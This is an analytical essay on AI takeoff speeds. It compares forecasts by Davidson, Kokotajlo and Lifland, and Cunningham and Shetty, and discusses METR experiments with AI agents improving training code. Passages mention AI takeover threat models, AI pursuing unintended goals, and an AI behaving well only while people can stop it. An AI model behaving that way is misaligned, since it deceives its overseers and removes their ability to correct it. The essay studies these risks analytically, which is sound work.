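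Drexler revisited the report in 2023, after large language models arrived. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could provide many services. He still thought the world looked like one of AI services, but he now suspected that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. This weakens his claim that comprehensive services will come before general agents. Christiano's argument is less affected, because it requires only that people have a somewhat weaker general system before a stronger one.

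### What a lead is worth

If these three are right, a new AI will face rivals and defenders who have AI too. Before a system tries to break into other people's computers, security teams will have used last year's model to look for the same flaws. A company that tries to dominate an industry will face competitors whose systems are only a little worse.

A lead of a given length gives a smaller advantage if AI improves without sudden jumps. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and its systems become twice as capable every year, on some agreed scale. Its best system will be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. But if a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky expects falls within those six months, the leader will have abilities its rival lacks altogether.

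The value of a lead also depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubled every two weeks, as output would in Hanson's fastest scenario, a six-month lead would amount to 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000. At that speed, gradual progress would not protect the follower. Hanson's expectation that gains will be widely shared therefore depends on trade and copying, and a laboratory could prevent both by keeping its methods secret.

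Christiano expected that people would probably already be alarmed by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Covid. The disease spread in fairly predictable waves, but American drug regulators kept to their usual pace, and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their own doses. The example gives good reason to doubt that visible danger will make governments prepare well. It is less relevant to whether rivals will have AI, since companies will buy useful systems for profit whether or not anyone is alarmed.

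### Adoption as the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that AI's effects can come only as fast as people adopt it. They think strong limits already slow adoption wherever mistakes would do serious harm. American regulators supervise medical devices, for example, and the European Union's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems. They expect AI to keep spreading slowly in such work.

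Critics replied by pointing to the social network X, which in July 2025 released an update that led its built-in chatbot to call itself "MechaHitler". The incident shows that a company can put a badly tested system in front of millions of people when no regulator has to approve it first. It doesn't refute the claim about high-risk work, because a chatbot on a social network is very different from a medical device.

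Slow adoption can support either comparison. It limits what each new model does to the economy, so forecasters should expect modest changes from year to year. It also leaves most of the world as humans made it, which Yudkowsky's forecast requires. Forecasters still disagree about whether rules that restrain companies and their customers would also restrain an AI trying to evade them.

### The objection to world output

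Kokotajlo objects to Christiano's test because the most important event in a takeoff might not affect world output until much later. He is mainly interested in the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. The abilities that speed up growth may differ from those that bring about the point of no return, and each will take effect after its own delay, so he sees no reason to expect faster growth and the point of no return to coincide. For example, an AI that influenced a government could be worth running at a million dollars a day, but an AI that automates ordinary jobs has to cost less than the workers. Rival powers might also keep their best systems to themselves, which would keep growth low while the technology advanced.

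Kokotajlo compares this with European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Someone who watched only output would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, since there are probably others that point the opposite way.

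Two of his scenarios show that the test can be wrong in either direction. In the first, weaker AI is very profitable, several projects are near the frontier and everyone is worried, but new technology takes years to spread enough to affect world output. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300%, which the test counts as a fast takeoff despite years of warning. In the second, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon overcomes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the test counts this as a slow takeoff, though people had little time to prepare.

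Christiano's claim about the order of events can be kept without using world output to measure it. Kokotajlo suggests judging it by conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures had given warning, whether the most important AIs differed from one another, whether people recognised the risk, whether several projects were close to the frontier, and whether the world had already become strange. Christiano could be right about all of these even if output never doubled in four years. These questions are harder to settle than a growth rate, but Kokotajlo accepts that because he thinks they capture what matters.

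A four-year doubling would still be strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy before its most explosive phase, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, partly because the test depends on timing. If the first one-year doubling came in 2030, the takeoff could count as slow only if output had doubled over an earlier four-year period, starting no later than the beginning of 2026, which would take average growth of 19% a year. A forecaster who expects superintelligence to transform the economy within the next three years must therefore call the takeoff fast, however gradually the technology improves.

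### Shlegeris on the years before superintelligence

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the case in 2025 without relying on output. He criticised warnings from Yudkowsky and his colleagues that seemed to jump straight from today's world to superintelligence. He said such a forecast depends on one of two "tricky" hypotheses: that superintelligence will arrive in a world very similar to today's, or that the world will have changed in ways that don't affect the outcome.

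Shlegeris asked what would follow if AI about as good as humans at programming, AI research and computer security existed for several years before AI that was far better. Everyone would have clear evidence that AI mattered enormously, especially people at AI companies. Researchers could study these systems for signs that they were pursuing unintended goals, and could use them to speed up safety research and guard against stronger systems. The human-level systems would also be dangerous, but he thought people could probably control them. He judged that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, though he still put the overall chance at around 35%.

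One opponent compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city, where experience with the young dragon doesn't show what will happen the first time it is strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city down. This is a real problem because an AI that behaves well while people can stop it may behave differently once they can't. But the comparison includes only one dragon, while Shlegeris expects people to have other AI systems, nearly as capable, that they can use to study and guard the strongest one. His argument fails if those systems are not trustworthy either.

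Another commenter replied that both "tricky" hypotheses had become more plausible since 2021, because models were passing ever harder benchmarks before they had large economic effects. This pattern counts against Christiano's picture of a transformed economy more than against Shlegeris's argument. Most of the benefits Shlegeris describes require only that AI companies and safety researchers use the latest models, which they can do long before the rest of the economy adopts them. However, hospitals, banks and power companies that had not adopted AI would still be poorly defended.

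## How the main takeoff models set their starting point

Several forecasters have built numerical models of gradual AI progress. In the best known of these, AI improves continuously, and developers use each system in their research to build the next one sooner. This approach compares each system with its predecessor. But the modellers also had to decide when takeoff begins and what to measure AI's help against, and for those choices they often used a world where only humans had done the research.

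### Davidson's gap in effective compute

Davidson calculates the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. In his report for Open Philanthropy, his best guess was four orders of magnitude (10,000 times as much), though he found anything from one to eight plausible.

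The range is wide because the evidence conflicts. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human tasks, tripling the size of an AI model might be enough to cross the whole gap. Developers normally train a model three times as large on three times as much data, so this would take only about ten times the compute. On the other hand, AI may be far better at some tasks than at others. Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating the rest. AI could likewise automate a fifth of today's tasks without being close to automating the others. The chimpanzee comparison misses this possibility because it puts all minds on a single scale.

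The speed is the growth rate of the effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson calculates effective compute by multiplying the quality of the algorithms, the computing power a dollar buys and the dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. With humans doing all the research, he expected effective compute to grow about fivefold a year at first. Growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year once developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips. Growth would average about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude would take about eight years.

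A fuller simulation added bottlenecks in human research and raised the figure to 12 years. Davidson then let AI do part of the research. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast at 40%. Much of the gain comes from researchers moving to the tasks that AI can't yet do. At 20% automation, this gives each remaining task 1.25 times as much labour. Research keeps speeding up as AI takes over more tasks, which shortens takeoff from 12 years to five.

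In Davidson's model, laboratories therefore take more than twice as long to cross the same gap if they build each new system only to demonstrate it as they do if they put it to work. This comparison is the model's clearest measure of how much the weaker systems matter.

He also ran the simulation many times with different inputs, which gave a median of about three years. One reason it fell below five is that a very large gap is impossible in runs where human-level AI is easy to train. Another is that AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement, partly to allow for sudden jumps and for delays in using new systems. His odds depend on which tasks he counts:

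| Length of takeoff | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | From 20% to 100% of AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Both columns describe the same expected future. Davidson thinks AI will take over AI research before other work. By the time it can do 20% of the tasks in the economy, he expects it to be doing more than 20% of the research, so progress will already have sped up when the measured period starts. Measuring by research tasks instead starts the period earlier and includes some of the slower years before the speed-up. The period also ends earlier, but by less, so his median rises from three years to five. A reader who saw only the two medians might think they came from forecasters who disagreed about the technology.

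Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". At 5%, a single application such as self-driving cars could mark the start of takeoff, and at 50%, AI might already have transformed the economy. His assumption about how hard human-level AI is to train matters even more. His median was 10³⁶ computing operations using 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to 10³¹ would raise his odds of a takeoff in under a year from 25% to 40%. This is because the gap between the starting point and human-level AI would probably be smaller, and developers would still be using a small share of the world's chips when they began to cross it, so they could speed up quickly by buying more.

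Davidson's AI always enters a laboratory that its predecessors have changed, but it is less clear how much they have changed the wider economy. He counts a task as one that AI can readily automate if firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritized them. Takeoff, as he measures it, can therefore start and finish while most firms make none of these changes. Davidson guesses that, if AI remains under human control, it will take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95% of them, compared with about three years for the corresponding rise in what AI is able to do. He also gives a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, or about 3% of world output, when it becomes able to disempower humanity. In that case, the most capable systems would enter an economy that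 AI had barely changed.

Davidson's measure of progress also comes from the world before advanced AI, because he weights each task by its economic value in 2020. He acknowledges the difficulty that as AI takes over some of those tasks, people will find new ones, as they did after 1700. An AI that goes from performing 60% of the 2020 tasks to 70% has improved by a definite amount, but that improvement may be worth much more or much less in an economy that has already reorganised around AI doing the first 60%.

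### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland start much later, with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They take its arrival date in their scenario, March 2027, as given and estimate how long superintelligence would take from there.

For each stretch between milestones, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help, and then how much AI would speed them up. Their central estimates are:

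| Milestone | Unaided research needed to reach the next milestone | Research multiplier | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher but is faster and cheap to copy | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
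| Superintelligence | | 2,000 | April 2028 |

The three durations add up to 118 years of human research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to complete in about 13 months. They assumed the multiplier would rise gradually between milestones. The 19-year stretch would take nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and less than a month at 250. Their simulation, which uses the values in between, gives a median of 0.3 years, or between three and four months.

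The 19 years come from an argument about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI will match a typical researcher at the leading company after about ten years of human research in total, and the best researcher after five more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away on their scale of ability, so reaching it means multiplying the total by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to almost 34, a difference of 19. If the earlier step had needed ten years instead of five, the same method would have given 60 years.

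Small changes in the inputs therefore produce very different forecasts. The 80% interval for the 19-year stretch runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the interval for the 95-year stretch runs from 2.4 to a million years. The median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so the forecast is better evidence that takeoff could take about a year than that it will take that long.

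The multipliers are also rough. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways that plentiful programming labour would save time. Researchers could give all their computing power to the most urgent project, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruined a run. Multiplying their guesses for each gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high, so they relied mainly on surveys for that milestone. They accept that this casts doubt on the 5 too, although they also left out the help the coder would give in choosing experiments.

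In one of the surveys, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that each of their colleagues had 30 AI copies of themselves working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how much this would speed up AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because about half of recent progress had come from larger training runs, which the copies would do little to speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the AI would match the company's best researcher, whereas each copy would match the colleague it came from. The result was close to the 25 they used.

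The survey took place in March 2024, when people did almost all the research at these companies. It in effect asked respondents to imagine adding a huge AI workforce to a human laboratory, which is an unprepared-world comparison. But the forecast applies their answers to a laboratory where superhuman coders have already been improving the software for months when the superhuman AI researcher arrives. If those coders have already made the improvements that suit AI best, the multiplier for the remaining work could be lower than the survey suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for ideas becoming harder for humans to find, but they don't separately allow for AI using up the easy gains.

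The forecast also holds computing power fixed, so no milestone depends on a larger training run. The milestones don't depend on customers either, so the AI company can progress from a superhuman coder to superintelligence while the rest of the economy stays the same.

### A ten-year stretch of research

To see how much the choice of baseline can matter, suppose a stretch of research would take unaided humans ten years, and AI's research multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds. The multiplier then grows by about 17% with each year's worth of unaided human work that the laboratory completes, and it reaches about 11 halfway through the work.

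If *T* is the unaided time and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, the calendar time is

*T* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*).

With these numbers, the ten years' worth of work takes 10 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or about one year. The first five years' worth takes eight months, and the second five years' worth takes less than four months. The same formula reproduces the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation for their last two stretches.

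Suppose the forecaster estimated the multiplier from problems AI had not yet worked on, and the multiplier is half as large on problems where earlier AI has already made the easy improvements. If the whole stretch consists of problems where the easy improvements have been made, the multiplier rises from 2.5 to 12.5 and the stretch takes two years. If half of the work at each stage is on problems AI has not yet worked on, the stretch takes a year and a half.

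Halving every multiplier in the AI 2027 forecast would likewise double its 13 months and move the median date of superintelligence from April 2028 to about May 2029. That is a large difference for a company or government with a year to prepare. Choosing the wrong baseline for the multiplier would put the forecast off by a factor of two in this example, but the uncertainty about the durations is much larger. The top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval for the 19-year stretch is more than 160 times the bottom.

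### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 takeoff forecast with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model covers the years before and after full coding automation in one calculation, so it has to estimate how much help the weaker systems give before that point. The earlier forecast could skip this estimate because it started with a superhuman coder.

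The modellers start by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the horizon they think an AI would need to replace a company's whole programming staff. They call this milestone the automated coder. They convert that horizon into a required amount of effective compute and simulate how soon a leading company will reach it. At each step, the company's human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute and make the AI more useful in the next step.

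Once AI has automated coding, the main variable is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, which the modellers call research taste. The simulation follows the growth of this skill until AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher and then a superintelligence.

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The group's earlier model had predicted one in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, or in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new forecast for full coding automation was therefore three to five years later.

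The largest part of the five-year shift, about two years, came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it could fully automate coding. The modellers had mistakenly ignored diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would keep progress at double speed forever, even as new ideas became harder to find. They had also given intermediate systems too much of the superhuman coder's speedup, partly because of a programming error. In the old model, a system halfway to the superhuman coder in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, was meant to provide half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.2x if the full speedup is 5x. The new model gives such a system a smaller effect. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from revised inputs, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the time researchers spend waiting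 for experiments.

Both mistakes concerned how much each modest improvement adds to a laboratory that already uses AI, so someone who pictured only the finished superhuman coder would have had no reason to look for them. Correcting them moved the forecast by years without changing what the finished system could do.

The new model also gave a slower takeoff in the median case. In that case, better research taste alone would not keep each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last, although growing computing power could still speed up progress. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips.

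In this model, each AI inside the company always follows a slightly weaker one, but the modellers define the milestones by what an AI could do if it appeared today. An automated coder, for example, could do as much in a present-day AI company as all the human programmers working without AI. This gives the forecast a fixed target, though like other human baselines it leaves out the help that earlier AI will already be giving.

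### Revisions in 2026

The modellers changed their forecasts three times in the following year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded from METR's newer measurements that time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

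Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a programming staff. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The simplest version of the second method subtracts 1 from the speedup, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the remainder was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The remainder would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

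Time horizons and revenue gave similar dates, which made the modellers somewhat more confident. But the starting value in the programmer method is very uncertain. An Anthropic survey of its own staff gave an average speedup of 4x, while a METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR considered that range too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less willing to take part.

The August revision also stopped the model from counting AI's help twice. The AI Futures Project had been treating the current pace of progress as the pace humans would have achieved alone. Suppose time horizons double every four months while AI help makes effective compute grow 25% faster. A modeller who assumes the slower, human-only growth will underestimate how much effective compute a doubling takes. Projecting forward at the actual rate then gives a doubling every 3.2 months, even though the four-month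 figure already includes AI's help. The correction matters more as AI contributes more, because the current pace moves further from the human-only pace.

The model also now simulates the training of each new system, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. A better algorithm improves the AI only after the company has trained a model with it. The modellers also said that their dates assume companies will go as fast as the technology allows.

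In November, new evidence made the August forecast out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. In their August forecast, the chance of this was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

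The 1.7 figure covers overall progress, so it is not directly comparable with the multipliers in AI 2027, which cover only algorithmic progress. If half of all progress still comes from larger training runs and AI has not sped up that half, algorithmic progress must be about 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall figure of 1.7. METR also used a different baseline. It compared recent progress with progress before October 2025, when programmers were already using AI, so 1.7 may slightly understate the speedup over humans working without AI.

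Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The median date was February 2027 in their simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argued that such forecasts overstate what AI can do in real work, where OpenAI's own data showed that the length of task its systems could complete grew much more slowly.

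If METR is right about Anthropic, the modellers went too far in reducing the help they expected from weaker systems. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the current speedup is five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on most measures was behind the scenario. Outsiders can't fully check the new estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations also thought much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

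## A model in which earlier AI uses up the easy gains

The forecasts by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues allow for ideas becoming harder to find, but they treat the remaining ideas as a single stock. Cunningham and Shetty divide that stock into ideas an AI agent can find and ideas it can't. Their April 2026 model compares improving an algorithm to picking apples. Humans can reach every apple but pick slowly, while a robot picks quickly but only up to a certain height. Once the robot has cleared the lower branches, a second robot of the same height finds almost nothing, and a slightly taller one gets only the apples just above.

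### The equation

Each apple is a possible improvement. After humans and agents have both worked on a problem, the share of all possible gains that remains is

*L* × exp(−*rH*·*xH* − *rA*·*xA*) + (1 − *L*) × exp(−*rH*·*xH*).

*L* is the share of gains within the agent's reach, *xH* and *xA* are the amounts spent on human and agent effort, and *rH* and *rA* are the rates at which that spending finds the remaining gains. The first term covers gains that both humans and agents can find, and the second covers gains that only humans can find. The exponentials mean that each further dollar finds the same fraction of what remains within reach. An agent that leaves half of the reachable gains unfound after $1,000 will leave a quarter unfound after $2,000.

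AI agents can find some gains that are hard for people to find. In one programming contest, an agent noticed that the software had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that human contestants had missed for months.

The model assumes that agents find gains faster than humans for the same money, so they lead at first. But an agent working alone can never take more than a share *L* of the gains. Suppose *L* is 0.6 and the agent finds gains ten times as fast per dollar. With equal budgets, the agent stays ahead until each side has taken about 60% of the gains, and humans lead from then on. Wijk, Lin and colleagues had already found this pattern in *RE-Bench* in 2024. Agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but lost when both had eight hours or more.

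A laboratory that wants the most progress for its money should therefore pay for agents first. It should switch to humans when another dollar spent on either would find the same amount, which happens when *rA*·*xA* reaches

ln[*L*(*rA* − *rH*) ÷ ((1 − *L*)*rH*)].

With the same numbers, that is ln(13.5), or 2.6. By then the agent has taken 56% of all the gains.

### A worked example

Suppose nobody has worked on a problem, its gains are spread evenly over the tree, and *rA*·*xA* is 3 for each run of an agent. Each run then takes 95% of the remaining gains within the agent's reach, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. If the agent's *L* is 0.6, the first run takes 57% of all the gains. A second identical run takes 95% of the 3% still within reach, so doubling the spending raises the total only to 60%.

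A successor with an *L* of 0.7 would take 67% of an untouched problem. If the first agent has already made one run, the successor takes only 12%. About nine and a half of those points come from gains the first agent could not reach, and almost three come from gains that another run of the first agent would have found.

The last column of the table shows how long humans would need to make the same gain from the same starting point, if they could make 63% of the possible gains on an untouched problem in a year (*rH*·*xH* = 1).

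| Agent | Starting point | Share of all gains taken | Human time for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, *L* = 0.6 | Untouched | 57% | 10 months |
| First agent again | After its first run | 3% | Under 1 month |
| Successor, *L* = 0.7 | Untouched | 67% | 13 months |
| Successor | After the first agent's run | 12% | 4 months |

The successor is the same system in both of its rows, but a forecaster would credit it with 13 months of human work under the unprepared-world comparison and four months under the predecessor comparison. About a third of the gains are left either way, because in the predecessor comparison the first agent has already done most of the work.

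The difference shrinks if the successor is much more capable. A successor with an *L* of 0.95 would take 90% of an untouched problem and still take 36% after the first agent's run. A large jump in capability can therefore matter even where people have made full use of weaker AI.

### Why the starting point matters

How an agent compares with humans depends on earlier work on the problem by other agents, but not on earlier work by humans. Humans find easy and hard gains at the same rate, so their work leaves the mix of the two unchanged. If they have found half of each, the first agent's run will find 28% of the original gains instead of 57%. But humans would also find new gains half as fast, so the run would still equal ten months of human work. An earlier agent takes only the easy gains, so a similar agent that comes later will be far behind the humans.

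Two laboratories with equally good algorithms can therefore differ greatly in how much more they stand to gain. Suppose each has achieved 57% of the possible gains, one using only humans and the other using only the first agent. If both now run that agent, the laboratory that used humans gains another 25% of the original total, while the one that already used the agent gains another 3%.

Tests that start an agent on code that only people have tuned will become a worse guide as agents spread, because less of that code will remain.

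Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what agents could add to well-studied optimization problems in March 2026. In their introduction they put it at "about 1 week" of professional work, citing Ryan Greenblatt's tentative judgement that an AI had made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on one task. Later they put it at "around a month", which they call a very loose reading of the evidence, and they don't explain the difference. Both figures are limits on what one generation of agents can add before it stalls, so running a one-week agent twice would not give a company two weeks of work.

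### A jump or a faster pace

A research multiplier speeds up all later work. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human pace. Human effort removes the same fraction of the remaining gains per dollar before and after the jump.

Frequent jumps can look like a faster pace. Suppose each generation reaches another tenth of the tree and takes everything within reach. As *L* rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the new agents remove a quarter, then a third, then half of what was left. With a new generation every two months, progress would look like rapid acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty also expect actual progress to look smooth, because developers release models and improve the software around them so often. If releases stopped, researchers with a true multiplier would continue at the faster pace, while those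 in the apple-picking model would soon return to the human pace.

Most models of AI research cannot represent this difference because they describe progress with a single number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) begins with a standard model of this kind, which the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995. The number is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable AI. The rate of improvement depends only on that number and the amount of research labour, so the two laboratories in the example above would have identical prospects.

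Some modellers treat AI as a tool that makes human researchers faster, and others treat it as a supply of artificial researchers who can do everything humans can. Agents in the apple-picking model fit neither description, since they work on their own but can't replace people. The AI Futures Model comes closer because it includes research taste, but Cunningham and Shetty think it could not reproduce their results, since it too represents the state of the software with one number.

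Cunningham and Shetty's tree has a fixed number of apples, but they avoid a ceiling on progress by converting the share of apples left into efficiency on a logarithmic scale. A ceiling would fit badly with a field where the time needed to train a GPT-2-level model has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. In the simplest case of their scale, each halving of the remaining apples adds the same amount of efficiency, so going from 2% left to 1% adds as much as going from 100% to 50%. Humans can therefore keep improving the algorithm indefinitely, while an agent working alone still stalls.

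Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. They suppose that training a model requires two processes and that AI can improve only one of them. If each process takes half the computing power, halving the amount one needs reduces the total by 25%. Halving it again saves only another 12.5% of the original total, and further improvements to that process can never cut the total by more than half. They call this burst of progress a growth spurt. It ends unless AI begins to improve the other process too.

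### When the robot grows taller

An improvement to an AI algorithm can help developers build a better agent, which may then reach gains that the last one couldn't. In the dynamic version of the model, each period is one generation of AI. Its agents take everything within their reach, and humans take a fixed fraction of the rest. The next generation's reach depends on *a*, the total harvest so far:

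next *L* = β × (*a* − *a*₀).

Here *a*₀ is the harvest needed to build the first useful agent, and β is the reach that each further unit adds. Until the harvest passes *a*₀, humans work alone with diminishing returns.

Progress sustains itself without further human work if β × *f*(*L*) is greater than 1, where *f*(*L*) is how densely the gains are packed at the height the agents have just reached. Suppose the gains are spread evenly, so that *f* is 1, and the latest generation has raised *L* by 4 points to 0.60. If β is 1.5, the next four generations add 6, 9, 13.5 and about 20 points, and the fourth can reach gains that no human can. If β is 0.5, the next generations add 2 points, then 1, then 0.5, and so on, and *L* never exceeds 0.64.

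This product plays the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor, but it can change with height. If gains are only a third as dense above 0.66, a β of 1.5 gives a product of 0.5 there, and the runaway dies out soon after it begins. Cunningham and Shetty present the dynamic version only as a proof of concept and have not estimated β or the density of gains for any real problem.

Their condition also assumes that humans have taken none of the gains at the height in question. By their equations, if humans have already taken a share *h* of the gains there, the product must be multiplied by (1 − *h*). Where people have taken half, each unit of harvest has to add twice as much reach to keep progress accelerating. In these terms, Yudkowsky's suspicion that humanity has left a great deal undone is a suspicion that *h* is small. The more thoroughly people have worked on AI algorithms, the fewer gains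 remain for self-improving agents, at least until those agents can reach gains beyond human ability.

Cunningham and Shetty restate the condition in terms of time horizons. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of an agent's horizon improves its research enough to more than double the horizon of the next generation. To apply that test, researchers would have to measure every generation from comparable starting points. Otherwise a better agent could appear to have a shorter horizon only because a good agent came before it.

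### What happened when agents kept working

In July, METR (2026) compared human and agent spending on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a 1% speedup cost humans roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. That cost stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which fits the takeoff model's assumption that human effort gives steady proportional returns.

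METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. The two oldest made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and matched what humans could have done for the same money up to a budget of about $2,300. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and matched humans up to about $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, those budgets would buy 15 to 22 hours of human work. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of these gains and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

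Those crossover budgets depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8 would fall behind humans at a budget of $120 if a 1% speedup cost humans $1,000 instead of $2,500, and at $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The conclusion that the agents made only a small contribution is much more certain than any estimate of how many hours of human work they matched.

The newer agents' gains fell off less abruptly than the equation predicts. Each doubling of spending brought roughly the same additional speedup, even at thousands of dollars. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a similar pattern in a related contest, where agents try to reach the standard in as few training steps as possible and may change only the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 3,010 in its first 24 hours and to 2,726 by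 the end of a run lasting 8.7 days. The almost eight additional days roughly doubled the gain but left it short of the human record of 2,600 steps.

A likely reason is that the equation treats all the gains within an agent's reach as equally easy to find. If some take a hundred times as long to find as others, the agent will slow down gradually. A second run would then give a company more than the 3% in the worked example, though still far less than the first.

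Agents had already contributed to the record that METR's experiment started from, so the experiment is not a clean test of whether earlier agents use up the easy gains. METR had also tried starting from a much older record, but the models seemed to have already learned some of the improvements people had made since.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The model treats the tree as fixed, but a human discovery can create new work for agents. In 2024 contestants in the speedrun invented Muon, an optimizer that cut training time by 21%. One of GPT-5.5's small improvements in METR's experiment was to delay a change in Muon's settings near the end of training, which would have been impossible before Muon existed. METR (2026) classified 77 records from the contest and found deep human ideas throughout, not only at the start, so human discoveries may continue to create work for agents.

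In *the era of (auto) research*, Elie Bakouch (2026) of the AI company Prime Intellect recounts that after people overtook his agents in the optimizer contest, he restarted the agents with the latest human records. They then beat the best human result of 2,990 steps by 40 and 60 steps. The human discoveries may have opened up new easy gains. But the agents also started with their own earlier improvements, so they may have won partly by combining two existing sets of gains. Bakouch says they mixed known methods cleverly but invented no new optimizer.

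If human discoveries regularly open up new gains for agents, the one-time jump becomes a lasting speedup. Suppose every 1% improvement by humans lets agents find another 0.5%. Progress then runs at 1.5 times the human pace for as long as the humans continue, which is what a research multiplier describes.

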